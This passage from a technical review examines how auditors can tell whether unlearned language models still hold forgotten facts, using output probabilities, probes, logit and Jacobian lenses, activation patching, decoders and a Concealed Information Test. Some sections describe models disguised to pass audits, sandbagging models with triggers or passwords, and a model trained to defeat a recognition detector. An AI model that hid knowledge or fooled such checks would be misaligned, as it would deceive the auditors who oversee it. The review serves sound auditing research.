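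After NPO, GPT-2's average log-probability for the forgotten answers fell to −33 nats in one run and −36 in another. The drops in Qwen3 were similar or larger, except with RMU. For every unlearned model, the AUROC against the reference was between 0.10 and 0.17, so a random forgotten answer scored higher in the unlearned model than a random one did in the reference only 10% to 17% of the time. Differences between retrained references were too small to explain this. Even in Qwen3, where they were larger, the AUROC between two references was never below 0.37.

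Some of the drop came from general damage, which Kaleem estimated using people none of the models had been taught about. The table shows how far, in nats, the unlearned models fell below the reference.

| Model and method | General drop, from control people | Extra drop for forgotten people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO, run 1 | 15.9 | 7.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-2, NPO, run 2 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 26.5 |
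| Qwen3, NPO, run 1 | 11.4 | 26.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3, NPO, run 2 | 14.6 | 31.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3, NPO, run 3 | 10.0 | 13.2 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

In GPT-2, about two-thirds of the drop was not specific to the forgotten people. The extra drop for those people was still clearly above zero in every model. Overshooting this much is unsurprising with NPO, which weakens only very late at Kaleem's setting.

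Kaleem's result is the opposite of Yang and Yeung's, although Kaleem describes the two as the same phenomenon and cites Yang and Yeung's figure of 2.82 nats below the never-learned level. That figure is a loss, so a value below the never-learned level means that the answer is too probable, whereas Kaleem reports log-probabilities, for which a value below the reference means that the answer is too improbable.

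Both findings can be correct, and could even hold for the same model, if unlearning makes an answer much less probable in the wordings it trains on but leaves it probable in others. The 2.82 nats figure also covers only models that came close to the reference in the trained wordings, which would exclude many that had made the answer less probable than the reference does. In a separate comparison, Yang and Yeung found that gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference's, which agrees with Kaleem's result.

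### Scoring below chance

Forensic psychologists also treat too many wrong answers as evidence of memory. In symptom validity testing, a suspect who reports no memory of a crime answers two-choice questions about it. Somebody who remembers nothing should get about half of them right. A much lower score suggests that the suspect recognises the right answers and avoids them.

*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a man who said he could not remember stabbing his girlfriend. Investigators had reconstructed the crime without telling him the details, and examiners wrote 25 two-choice questions about it. Ten forensic psychologists picked the more plausible answer to each question, and the examiners discarded five whose answers were not equally plausible. The man got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong. Someone guessing would get at least 14 wrong about 5.8% of the time.

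The 5.8% is the probability of such a low score if the man was guessing. Jelicic wrongly concludes from it that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. That chance also depends on how common genuine amnesia is among such suspects. Zago, Piacquadio and colleagues (2019) make the same mistake in *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia*, but they also describe a clearer case. A man charged with murdering his wife correctly picked only three of 20 listed words in a two-choice test. A guesser would score that low about once in 800 attempts.

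An auditor could test Kaleem's 48 forgotten facts in a similar way. For each person, the auditor pairs the true birth city with another of the 12 cities, chosen at random, and checks which one the model gives the higher probability. A model with no information should favour the true city in about 24 pairs, and the probability of it doing so in 14 or fewer by chance is about 0.003. The auditor should also run the same pairs on the never-taught reference to check whether the true cities were less plausible from the start, which is the purpose Jelicic's panel served.

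Comparing two cities also cancels out any drop in probability that they share. Unlearning might make every city less probable after a forgotten person's name, so a low probability for one city alone could reveal whom the developer targeted but not where that person was born.

The model's ordinary replies would be far less sensitive. Someone guessing at random among 12 cities would name the right one for about four of the 48 people, and would get none right 1.5% of the time.

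A score well below chance is hard to explain unless the person knows the answers, but many people who feign amnesia don't score that low. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that forced choice tests catch 40% to 60% of feigners and correctly clear about 95% of people who are guessing. In *Symptom validity testing of feigned dissociative disorder*, 20 students committed a mock crime and then pretended to have forgotten it, and 40% scored below chance. According to Orthey and colleagues, nearly half of feigners deliberately mix right and wrong answers so that their score looks like guessing.

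Language models may also underperform without avoiding the right answers. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to do badly on exam questions with ten options, and none scored below chance in any of four subjects. Llama-3-8B mostly moved its answers to options E and F, so it did better than usual on physics questions where E was correct. When Cacioli told the models to pick the least likely answer, the other two models scored as low as 2% to 3%, compared with 10% for guessing. These models were following instructions and had not been unlearned, but an auditor who uses lettered options should still vary their order, since a preference for certain letters can raise or lower the score.

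### What an unusually low probability proves

If a model gives an answer a much lower probability than the reference model does, and the drop is larger than for answers about people no model was taught about, the developer has very likely trained the model against that answer. If the drop is also specific to the right answer, it counts as residual knowledge under Deeb and Roger's definition.

A low probability for "florist" does not show that the old association survives or that any method could make the model say "florist" again. If a developer used NPO to push "florist" down in the never-taught reference, that model would end up with the same low probability, although it had never held the fact. Its weights would then reveal the answer, but only because the developer had put it there while suppressing it. Kaleem's results also include equally low probabilities from models that did still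 hold the facts, because they were built so that the facts remained in their lower layers.

Evidence that a developer tried to remove a fact can do harm even if nobody can recover the fact. Deepak, Mou and colleagues, in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that an observer who works out what was removed may learn what sensitive data the model was trained on. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier could detect unlearning from a model's outputs with over 90% accuracy, even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. That result does not identify which facts were removed.

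### Loss on slightly altered text

A single loss can look normal by coincidence, so *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovsky and Mendelson, 2025) measures how the loss changes when the text is altered slightly. The method creates 15 altered versions of each passage, in which each token has a 30% chance of being replaced by one of the 20 tokens closest to it in meaning, as measured with GPT-2. It summarises the losses on the original and altered versions in 14 numbers, including the average, the spread and the steepest change. A classifier then uses these numbers to label the passage as retained, forgotten or never seen.

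When a few words were swapped, the loss varied less for forgotten passages than for either of the other kinds, as would be expected if unlearning has trained a model to respond in the same unhelpful way to everything resembling a passage. Across all the models tested, the classifier's AUROC was about 0.82, compared with 0.62 for the best older method and 0.5 for the plain loss. It fell to about 0.75 when the passages were paraphrased.

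The results behind these averages vary widely. The classifier was almost perfect on some models unlearned on WMDP, but its AUROC for identifying forgotten passages was only 0.54 to 0.58 with TOFU's 5% forget set and 0.57 to 0.59 with a set of books. WMDP has no unseen texts to match its forget set, so Cohen and colleagues used its test set instead. If the two sets differ in style, a classifier could tell them apart even in a model before any unlearning. Running the classifier on the original models would show how much of the score comes from style, but they do not report doing so.

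The method also needs labelled examples, up to 1,000 for each benchmark, so it suits a developer who knows what the model was meant to forget. The flat loss is better evidence that the model has undergone unlearning on a passage than that it still remembers the passage, because retained passages, which the model certainly remembers, do not show a flat loss. Cohen and colleagues, however, interpret the flat loss as a residue of the forgotten text.

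### Outputs adjusted to look untaught

All these tests depend on the model's outputs, so somebody who controls the outputs can defeat them. Yang and Yeung demonstrated this with models that still held every fact but had the same fixed penalty applied to the forgotten answers. These models passed their rank test in 28 of the 45 cases, because it checks only for answers that are too probable. Checking for answers that are too improbable exposed most of the rest. In 12 cases, however, the penalty happened to bring the answers' probability close to the reference's, and the model passed every output-based test. A penalty chosen separately for each model would presumably succeed more often. People who feign symptoms defeat symptom validity testing in much the same way, by aiming for a score near 50%.

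Another disguise sent any question that named a forgotten subject to the base model and everything else to the original model. The rank test detected this disguise in 35 of 45 cases because the losses on forgotten facts exactly matched the base model's, while the losses on fresh facts came from the original model and had drifted during training. Yang and Yeung note that the models with the penalty would relearn the facts instantly, so an auditor could expose them by retraining them or examining their internal states.

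## Reading forgotten answers from a model's internal states

Yang and Yeung's disguised models lowered the probability of forgotten answers only at the output, so the facts remained in the models' earlier computations. An auditor with the weights can look for them there. For example, a question about the job of Basil's father does not contain the word "florist". If an auditor can recover "florist" from the activations the question produces, the word came from the model's weights, a lucky guess, or the auditor's own tool.

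### What a linear probe learns by itself

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model still holds the birth cities of forgotten people. The auditor runs it on sentences such as "Basil was born in the city of", records the activation h at the last token, and trains a linear probe that gives each city c the score

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c.

w_c is a list of weights as long as h, and b_c is a single number. Training adjusts both, but not the language model, until the right city gets the highest score on labelled examples. The auditor then tests the probe on other examples. High accuracy means a weighted sum of the activations is enough to identify the city. If accuracy is at chance, training found no such sum for that layer and token, although the city could be present elsewhere or in a more complicated form.

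The method's weakness is that the probe is trained on correct answers and may learn from them what the model does not hold. The clearest evidence of this comes from image classifiers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made networks forget one class of photographs, such as aeroplanes, and trained new networks without that class. They then froze each network and trained a probe on its last-layer activations, using labelled pictures of every class, including the forgotten one. The table gives percentage accuracy on the forgotten class for CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred).

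| Network | Own answers, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 79.0 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term | 0.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 |

A probe could identify 77% of aeroplanes from the activations of a network retrained without any aeroplane images. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transfer. The features a network learns for telling ships from birds also help to distinguish aeroplanes, and the probe needs only a few labelled aeroplanes to use them. Both unlearned networks seem to retain a lot of hidden knowledge if their probe results are compared with their own score of zero. If the retrained network is the baseline instead, only the network unlearned with random labels seems to retain any, and on CIFAR-100 neither does.

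This baseline evidently depends on how the experimenter trains the network and the probe, so an auditor cannot take it from someone else's experiment. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) used the same type of network and the same ten classes, but its probe recovered the forgotten class only 45.1% of the time from a retrained network, compared with 98.2% from the original.

Gao and colleagues treat lower probe accuracy as better without limit, even below the retrained network's score. They propose a method that ties each class's output weights to the average activation for that class. One version lowered probe accuracy to 31%, compared with 77% for the retrained network. If removal means matching a network that never saw aeroplanes, 31% is too low, and such a low score could itself reveal the forgotten class. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, which counts only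 the probe accuracy above the retrained network's.

Another of their experiments is better evidence of suppression, because it needs no probe. When they let several unlearning methods change only the last layer, accuracy on the forgotten class of CIFAR-10 still fell to about zero. The activations below that layer were identical to the original network's, so the standard score for forgetting does not distinguish this shallow change from deeper unlearning.

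### Random labels and unseen people

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech labels to every word in the vocabulary and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels were random, ELMo's activations could not encode them, so any success came from the probe memorising the label for each word. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

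| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real labels alone. The random labels show that the small neural network could have reached a high score with almost any labels, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random labels.

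*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that a control is needed but objects to this one. In the control task, "love" always has the same label, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb, so the control rewards pure memorising in a way the real task does not. Experimenters can design the control around the shortcut they are concerned about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from different points in a model's written reasoning, where position alone partly predicted success, so its control labels depended only on position.

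A probe can appear to read facts about people from a model when it is only recognising their names. Kaleem wrote six sentences about each invented person. A probe trained on five sentences about Basil and tested on the sixth could repeat the city it had seen with his name, even if the model was never taught about him. Kaleem therefore split the data by person, so that no probe trained on sentences about the people it was tested on. Such a probe has to learn the activation pattern for "born in Cairo" from other people and then find it in sentences about Basil. On the reference model, which was never taught about these people, it named the right city 10% of the time, close to the 8.3% expected from guessing among 12 cities.

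An auditor still needs a reference model even when the probe is trained and tested on different people. A name like Al-Kuwaiti suggests a birthplace, and a probe can learn to use such hints from other people's names. An auditor who picks the best layer for the unlearned model must also pick the best layer for the reference model.

### The logit lens and activation patching

The logit lens involves no training, so it cannot learn the answer from the auditor. It applies the model's own output step directly to the activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and gives the log-probability of "florist" at that depth. Kaleem applied it to models that had been unlearned with their lower layers frozen. The answer was as strong as in the original model up to the last frozen layer and disappeared only in the layers above.

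If the lens finds the answer, the model's output step could already have produced it at that depth. If it does not, the layer may still hold the answer in a form that only the later layers can decode. To test for this with activation patching, the auditor runs the original model on a question it can answer, followed by the answer. At one layer, the auditor replaces the activations from which the model predicts the answer with the corresponding ones from the unlearned model, runs the original model's remaining layers, and measures how far the answer's log-probability drops. A small drop means that the unlearned model's activations still carry the information the later layers need to predict the answer.

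Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned this into the Unlearning Depth Score. They patch every layer twice, once with activations from the never-taught reference and once with activations from the unlearned model. For each layer,

share erased = drop with the unlearned model / drop with the reference,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The score for a fact is the average share over the layers, weighted by the drop with the reference. Layers where that drop is 0.05 nats or less are left out. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is erased to the reference's level.

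The comparison with the reference also solves a problem with the method. The patch replaces only the activations that predict the answer, so the original model's later layers can still retrieve the fact from its own activations for Basil's name. They can do so equally well when the patch comes from the reference. If this happens, the drop with the reference is negligible and that layer does not count.

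In one example, a developer had trained a model to reply "I don't know" instead of the forgotten answer, "historical fiction". At layer 13, patching in the reference model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30 nats per token, and patching in the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.30, so the share erased was 23%. By the same score, the logit lens put the erasure at that layer at 100%. Across all layers, the share erased was 80% with the logit lens and 21% with patching. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had changed the form of the activations enough that the lens's fixed output step could not read the answer from them, but later layers could still use them.

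To check the score, they tested 30 models trained with TOFU's forget set and 30 trained without it. The AUROC was 0.971, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens and 0.648 for centred kernel alignment, the measure of overall similarity that Xu and colleagues also used. The low figure for centred kernel alignment weakens a result in Kim, Cha and Kim (2025). *Are We Truly Forgetting?* tested image classifiers made to forget 100 of 1,000 classes and found that, by this measure, the unlearned networks resembled the original more than a retrained one. The unlearned networks had clearly changed little inside, but overall similarity is a poor guide to whether particular knowledge is present.

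None of the 60 models in this check had undergone unlearning. The AUROC of 0.971 therefore shows that the score can distinguish models that learned the facts from models that never did, which is easier than distinguishing suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge. Kaleem's models with frozen layers would be a harder test.

A score of 0.77 best separated the two groups. With settings chosen by other measures, gradient difference scored 0.52, NPO 0.62 and RMU 0.67, so all three left the facts at least partly usable. However, multiplying NPO's learning rate by 2.5 raised its score by 0.2, past the 0.77 threshold.

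For one model trained to say "I don't know", the score was 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other kind. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a yes or a no but is unrelated to a book title. "Yes" may also be easy to guess, in which case the reference would differ little from the original model, and dividing by such a small drop would make the share unreliable.

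Patching can also miss a fact that remains in the model. If unlearning damages a model generally, its activations may no longer suit the original model's later layers, and the answer becomes improbable whether or not the fact remains. The score is capped at 1, so it cannot distinguish this damage from perfect removal. An auditor could detect the damage by also patching in activations for retained facts and looking for a large drop. Without a reference, the auditor can use the unlearned model's drop alone. This ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as the score did (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it gives no level at which a fact counts as removed.

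### Decoders trained on each layer

A trained decoder writes out an answer, whereas probes usually choose from a short list. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) copied an unlearned model's output matrix, attached the copy to a middle layer, and trained it to produce forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They trained the copy on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this for each layer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

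They explain why an answer can be in the activations but not in the output. The output step gives every token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities, and adding the same number c to all the scores changes nothing:

e^(z_i + c) / Σ e^(z_j + c) = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j).

If a fact shifts a model's activations in a direction that raises every token's score equally, the model's replies and probabilities will not change, but a decoder with a different output matrix could still detect the fact. Knowledge can therefore be hidden this way, but experiments are needed to determine whether unlearning methods do so.

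In a test on news articles, one forgotten fact was that Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party in 2005. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the decoder on layer 28 produced 2005. With all the methods tested, the model's own output repeated close to none of the articles word for word, but the decoders recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers.

On WMDP's biology questions, RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO. Li and colleagues had also found that linear probes recovered little from RMU models. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues had decoders write free answers, which another language model graded for leaked content, the RMU model leaked more than the NPO model. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank four options, and unlearning can disrupt that ranking while leaving much of the content needed for a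 written answer.

But the decoder is also a much more powerful learner than a probe. For the small Llama model used on TOFU, the output matrix has about 260 million weights. The decoder also trains on forgotten answers before it is tested. Unless the data split kept all the questions about each author together, about 16 of the 20 questions per author would be in the training data. The researchers don't report training a decoder on a reference model that was never taught the answers, and for virology no such model exists. A decoder could learn to write plausible biology and earn partial marks, since the grader gives them for partly relevant content. The stag party example is more convincing because a date is hard to guess, but it is a single example, and the TOFU test set had only 80 questions.

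It would be strong evidence of residual knowledge if a decoder recovered far more from the unlearned model than from a reference model. If the decoder recovers nothing, that is somewhat better evidence of absence than a failed linear probe, because the decoder can use more of the information in the activations. The result still covers only the prompts and layers tested.

### The Concealed Information Test in people

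All these methods require the auditor to know what the forgotten answer looks like in the activations. Forensic psychologists use the Concealed Information Test to measure recognition in general. An examiner attaches sensors to a suspect and asks, for example, whether the stolen item was a watch, a ring, a necklace or a bracelet. The options are equally plausible to an innocent person, but the thief recognises one of them and tends to sweat slightly more on hearing it, whatever he says aloud.

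Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, contrasts the test with the better-known polygraph questioning, in which the examiner asks suspects outright whether they did it. No bodily response is specific to lying, and the accusation may agitate an honest suspect just as much. The Concealed Information Test looks for the orienting response, a reaction to anything that has special significance for a person, and compares it only with the same person's reactions to the other options. The examiner can also calculate the risk of implicating an innocent person. With six questions and five options each, an innocent person has about a 1 in 15,625 chance of reacting most strongly to the right option on every question.

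In David Lykken's first experiment, in 1959, the test identified 88% of the students who had committed mock crimes and accused none of the innocent ones. According to *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, a later meta-analysis of laboratory studies found an average effect of 1.55 standard deviations for sweating, 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. In two studies of real Israeli police cases, the test accused only 2% and 5% of the innocent but missed 42% and 20% of the guilty, perhaps because the examiners had only about two questions per case.

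A positive result shows only recognition. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's a match!?* that it does not show where the memory came from, so an innocent person who read about the watch in a newspaper may fail the test. Tests of unlearning have the same problem when retained documents contain or imply the forgotten answer.

### Recognition in a language model

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the test by measuring activations instead of sweat. The model reads a question with its possible answers, and the experimenter records the activation at the last token of each option. From questions the model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto calculates a direction

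w = average of (activation for the correct option − mean activation for the wrong options).

For a new question, each option's score is the sum of the products from multiplying its activation by w, number by number. The highest-scoring option is taken to be the one the model recognises. Since w comes from other questions, it cannot contain the answer to the new one. It captures only what correct options have in common, and as few as ten known questions were enough to estimate it.

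Dingeto first told eight models to give wrong answers. The method found the right option for 70% to 87% of the questions the models knew and 28% to 40% of those they did not know. Guessing would give 25%. Recognition also survived in models trained to hide their abilities. It was 0.85 in a model trained to answer wrongly unless it saw a trigger, 0.93 in one that needed a password, and 0.90 in one protected by circuit breaking, a safety method that disrupts activations. It was lower, at 0.63, in a model that Dingeto had trained to imitate a weaker model's mistakes.

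The direction also affects which answer a model chooses. When Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option, the model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size.

After unlearning with RMU, by contrast, recognition in Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions it had never known. In a Qwen model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.36 with RMU and 0.38 with NPO. Recognition stayed higher in Zephyr, falling from 0.91 to 0.46 with RMU and 0.51 with NPO. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity in Gemma, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry, so part of the loss was collateral damage.

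Dingeto interprets this as the difference between hiding and erasure, and counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back. This is a weaker standard than removal from the weights. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the forgotten facts from RMU models by retraining them, and Dingeto accepts that retraining may bring knowledge back. RMU also acts directly on the activations that this method measures, so we would expect recognition to collapse even if much of the knowledge were still stored.

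The 0.35 baseline is imperfect too, because it comes from questions the model got wrong before unlearning, which are probably harder to guess than those it got right. A model never taught the forgotten material might therefore score above 0.35 on it. The confidence interval for the 0.39 score runs from 0.30 to 0.49, so the result is also consistent with some surviving recognition.

Dingeto acknowledges several other limits. The method needs a list of candidate answers, and it cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. To flag concealment in a deployed model, it needs an earlier version of the same model. Several of the models came from a single training run, as did the clean result for cybersecurity.

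A developer can also train a model to defeat this method. Dingeto did this by penalising any difference in recognition between the right option and the others. Recognition fell to 0.34, against a baseline of 0.31, though the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when given its trigger. A direction fixed in advance scored only 0.37 when Dingeto estimated and tested it on separate questions. An earlier score of 0.68, which seemed to show that the direction could detect the hidden knowledge, came from using the same questions for both.

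### When the output is just as informative

Sometimes an auditor does not need the activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write conclusions to logical arguments and tried to predict which conclusions were correct. A classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.82 for a probe on the activations of a four-billion-parameter model. Wrong conclusions tended to be fragments, which are easy to spot by reading. Unlearned models also often write broken text, so a probe that seems to detect forgotten knowledge may only be detecting that the model is about to write broken text.

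In another experiment, they asked a small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on forms of argument absent from its training data. The knowledge was mostly visible in the model's outputs rather than hidden, because the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The model's threshold for "yes" was too low, and moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with eight billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to less than 0.01.

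The probe got only some of its information from the reasoning. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached about 0.82, because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible. A similar check for unlearning would measure how well a probe does when the prompt leaves out Basil's name.

These models had not undergone unlearning. Activations may have a bigger advantage over output probabilities in unlearned models, because NPO and gradient difference change the output probabilities directly. Dingeto's results suggest that this advantage depends on how a model conceals its knowledge. When a model gave false answers with low confidence, its output probabilities revealed the concealment about as well as its activations did. As the false answers became more confident, the AUROC of the test on output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of the test on activations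 stayed near 0.95.

### Knowledge that no prompt activates

A model produces activations only while it processes a particular text. If the auditor's prompts do not cause the model to retrieve a fact stored in its weights, the activations will not contain that fact, and no probe, lens, decoder or patch applied to them can find it.

If RMU succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same vector for every question about Basil. RMU has not changed those layers, so they would still convert the original vector for Basil's father into "florist" if they received it. Every test of the activations would therefore come out negative, but retraining that repairs the early layers would bring the answer back. Kaleem's probes did no better on an RMU model than on the never-taught reference, even though the RMU model relearned the facts quickly.

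An auditor with a copy of the original model could get around part of this problem by patching in the opposite direction. The auditor would take the original model's activations from an early layer, before the logit lens or a probe can find "florist" in them, and insert them into the unlearned model. If the unlearned model then produces "florist", and the never-taught reference does not when given the same activations, the unlearned model's later layers still hold part of the fact. If the unlearned model does not produce "florist", its later layers may have lost the fact, or they may no longer be able to use the original model's activations.

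## How well the indirect tests agree, and whether they predict recovery

Kaleem's probes and relearning test gave conflicting results on the same RMU model, so an auditor who used only one of them might have trusted a wrong result. Researchers can find out which tests are reliable by running them on models whose contents they already know.

This kind of check has exposed at least one misleading test. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on text from books, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of the records. A common test of forgetting compares a model's losses on the removed records with its losses on records it never saw, and an AUROC near 0.5 counts as success. The retrained model scored 0.257, although its fine-tuning had included none of the removed records. The two groups of records probably differed before any were removed, because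 the benchmark had labelled the removed ones as likely parts of the base model's original training data and the others as unlikely. When the comparison records came from the same pool as the removed ones, the score was 0.523. Similarly, Yang and Yeung's never-taught reference met a set of fixed pass marks in only one of 45 cases.

### Models with known contents

Lee and colleagues tested 20 measures on models trained with and without TOFU's forget set. Their Unlearning Depth Score had the highest AUROC, 0.971, but TOFU's ratio of false to true answer probabilities, which needs only a model's outputs, reached 0.947. An output-based measure should do well on this test, because a model that has learned the facts and never undergone unlearning will state them. Detection is harder when a model holds the facts but no longer states them.

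Kaleem built such models by running NPO with the lower layers frozen: the first 9 or 11 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, and the first 21 or 27 of 28 in Qwen3-0.6B. For any input, the frozen layers produce the same activations as before unlearning, so whatever they encoded about the 48 forgotten people is still there. Kaleem compared these suppressed models with the original and with the never-taught reference, so every test covered models known to express the facts, to retain them without expressing them, and to lack them.

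More forgetting tends to bring more general damage to the model, and a test could pick up that damage instead of residual knowledge. Kaleem therefore took each model at the earliest point where it named the right city for at most 15% of the forgotten people, kept at least 80% of the original model's accuracy on retained people, and had a perplexity on ordinary text of at most 1.2 times the original's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the last condition allows the loss to rise by up to 0.18 nats.

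For the relearning test, Kaleem fine-tuned a model on half of the people it had been made to forget and measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half. To control for any general repair, Kaleem fine-tuned a second copy on people no model had been taught about.

The suppressed models' replies were almost useless as evidence. Compared with the reference, they gave an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 in the trained wordings and 0.51 to 0.58 in new ones. The indirect tests did much better. The table also shows the models that Kaleem unlearned without freezing the lower layers to hide facts.

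| Test (AUROC against the reference) | Suppressed models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

On most of the tests, other copies of the reference scored between 0.44 and 0.56 against the first copy, so chance differences in training do not explain the suppressed models' high scores.

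The logit lens result follows partly from how Kaleem built the models. If 27 of a model's 28 layers are frozen, the lens must give the same answer in the middle layers as it did in the original model. The probe result is more informative because it also holds at the last layer, after the layers that NPO changed.

The study also shows the value of running every test on the original model. In an unpublished earlier version, a software error gave GPT-2 the wrong word positions whenever it processed sentences of different lengths together. The original model appeared to know only 38% of the facts it had been taught, but 100% once Kaleem fixed the error. In an unlearned model, a low score caused by the same error could have been mistaken for successful forgetting.

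### Where the tests disagree

Kaleem concludes that probes and relearning give opposite results for both NPO and RMU. The evidence is strong for RMU, where the AUROC is about 0.5 for probes and 0.82 for relearning. It is much weaker for NPO on Qwen3, where probes and relearning have nearly the same range of AUROCs. With 48 people in each model, chance alone can produce an AUROC between roughly 0.38 and 0.62, and the relearning AUROCs of all three NPO models on Qwen3 fall within that range. One of the two NPO models on GPT-2 falls outside it, at 0.69.

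Kaleem's claim that the NPO models relearn much faster than the reference rests partly on another scale, where the reference's average gain is 0 and the original model's is 1. On this scale, the NPO models on Qwen3 score 0.70 to 0.84 and the RMU model scores 3.2. But the original model already answers nearly every question correctly, so retraining can hardly improve it, and its gain is a poor basis for comparison. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the original and the reference have similar gains. The relearning test also used only one copy of the reference, so it can't show how much the result varies between copies.

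Kaleem suggests that the remaining disagreement arises because relearning speed depends on how close the weights still are to the original ones, even if the activations no longer contain anything a linear probe can detect. The distillation experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this, since their student with old weights relearned quickly even though its outputs almost matched those of a model that was never taught the knowledge.

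The way Kaleem applied RMU suggests a more specific explanation. The method changed weights in only three of Qwen3's 28 layers, the 19th to the 21st, and scrambled activations only at the last token of the prompt and at the answer. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, and both reported results come from layers above the changed ones, so they rely on activations that RMU had altered. The first 18 layers are identical to the original model's, which makes this RMU model also a kind of suppressed model. The logit lens, which Kaleem scored by its highest reading across the middle layers, did detect a partial trace of the answers.

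A fact could also survive in a form too complicated for a linear probe. Kaleem's experiment cannot distinguish this from the other explanations, but a probe on the unchanged layers could help. If that probe found the cities as easily as in the original model, where the test was applied would be enough to explain the disagreement.

Probes and relearning sometimes agree. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model so that it stopped producing a memorised secret. A probe still read the secret perfectly, and retraining on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, depending on which weights they had edited.

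Kaleem also tested a rule from the earlier version of the study, which counted unlearning as specific to the forgotten people if their activations had moved at least 1.5 times as far as those of the control people. LEACE, a mathematical procedure that deletes everything a linear probe could use to read the city, failed the rule at every layer of GPT-2. On Qwen3, a suppressed model passed even though 27 of its layers had not changed. The distance that activations move is therefore a poor guide to whether they still carry a fact, which is a reason for caution about the PCA distance that Xu and colleagues used to predict relearning.

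Both of Kaleem's models are very small by current standards, and every fact is a single token learned in fine-tuning. Freezing the lower layers is only one way to hide a fact, so a test that detects facts hidden this way may miss facts hidden in other ways. Gradient difference never met the three conditions. NPO met them on Qwen3 only with a looser limit on perplexity, except in one run, and RMU only just met them, with 14.9% accuracy on the forgotten people. RMU had almost no effect on GPT-2, where accuracy stayed at or above 99% until the model became too damaged.

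### The Jacobian lens and J-Access

Kaleem asked whether tests can detect hidden facts. A developer planning to release a model may care more about whether a test can predict how easily someone will recover those facts. Song and colleagues studied this with a new readout of the model's internal states.

They chose the Jacobian lens because unlearning can change the form of the activations, which misleads the logit lens. For each layer, the lens uses a matrix J. Its entries record how much a small change in each number at that layer alters each number at a later layer, averaged over a large amount of ordinary text. For an activation h, the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary are

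scores = W × normalise(J × h),

where W is the model's output matrix. If J left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The matrix stands in for the layers that the logit lens skips, but only approximately, because those layers do not respond to every input in the same proportions.

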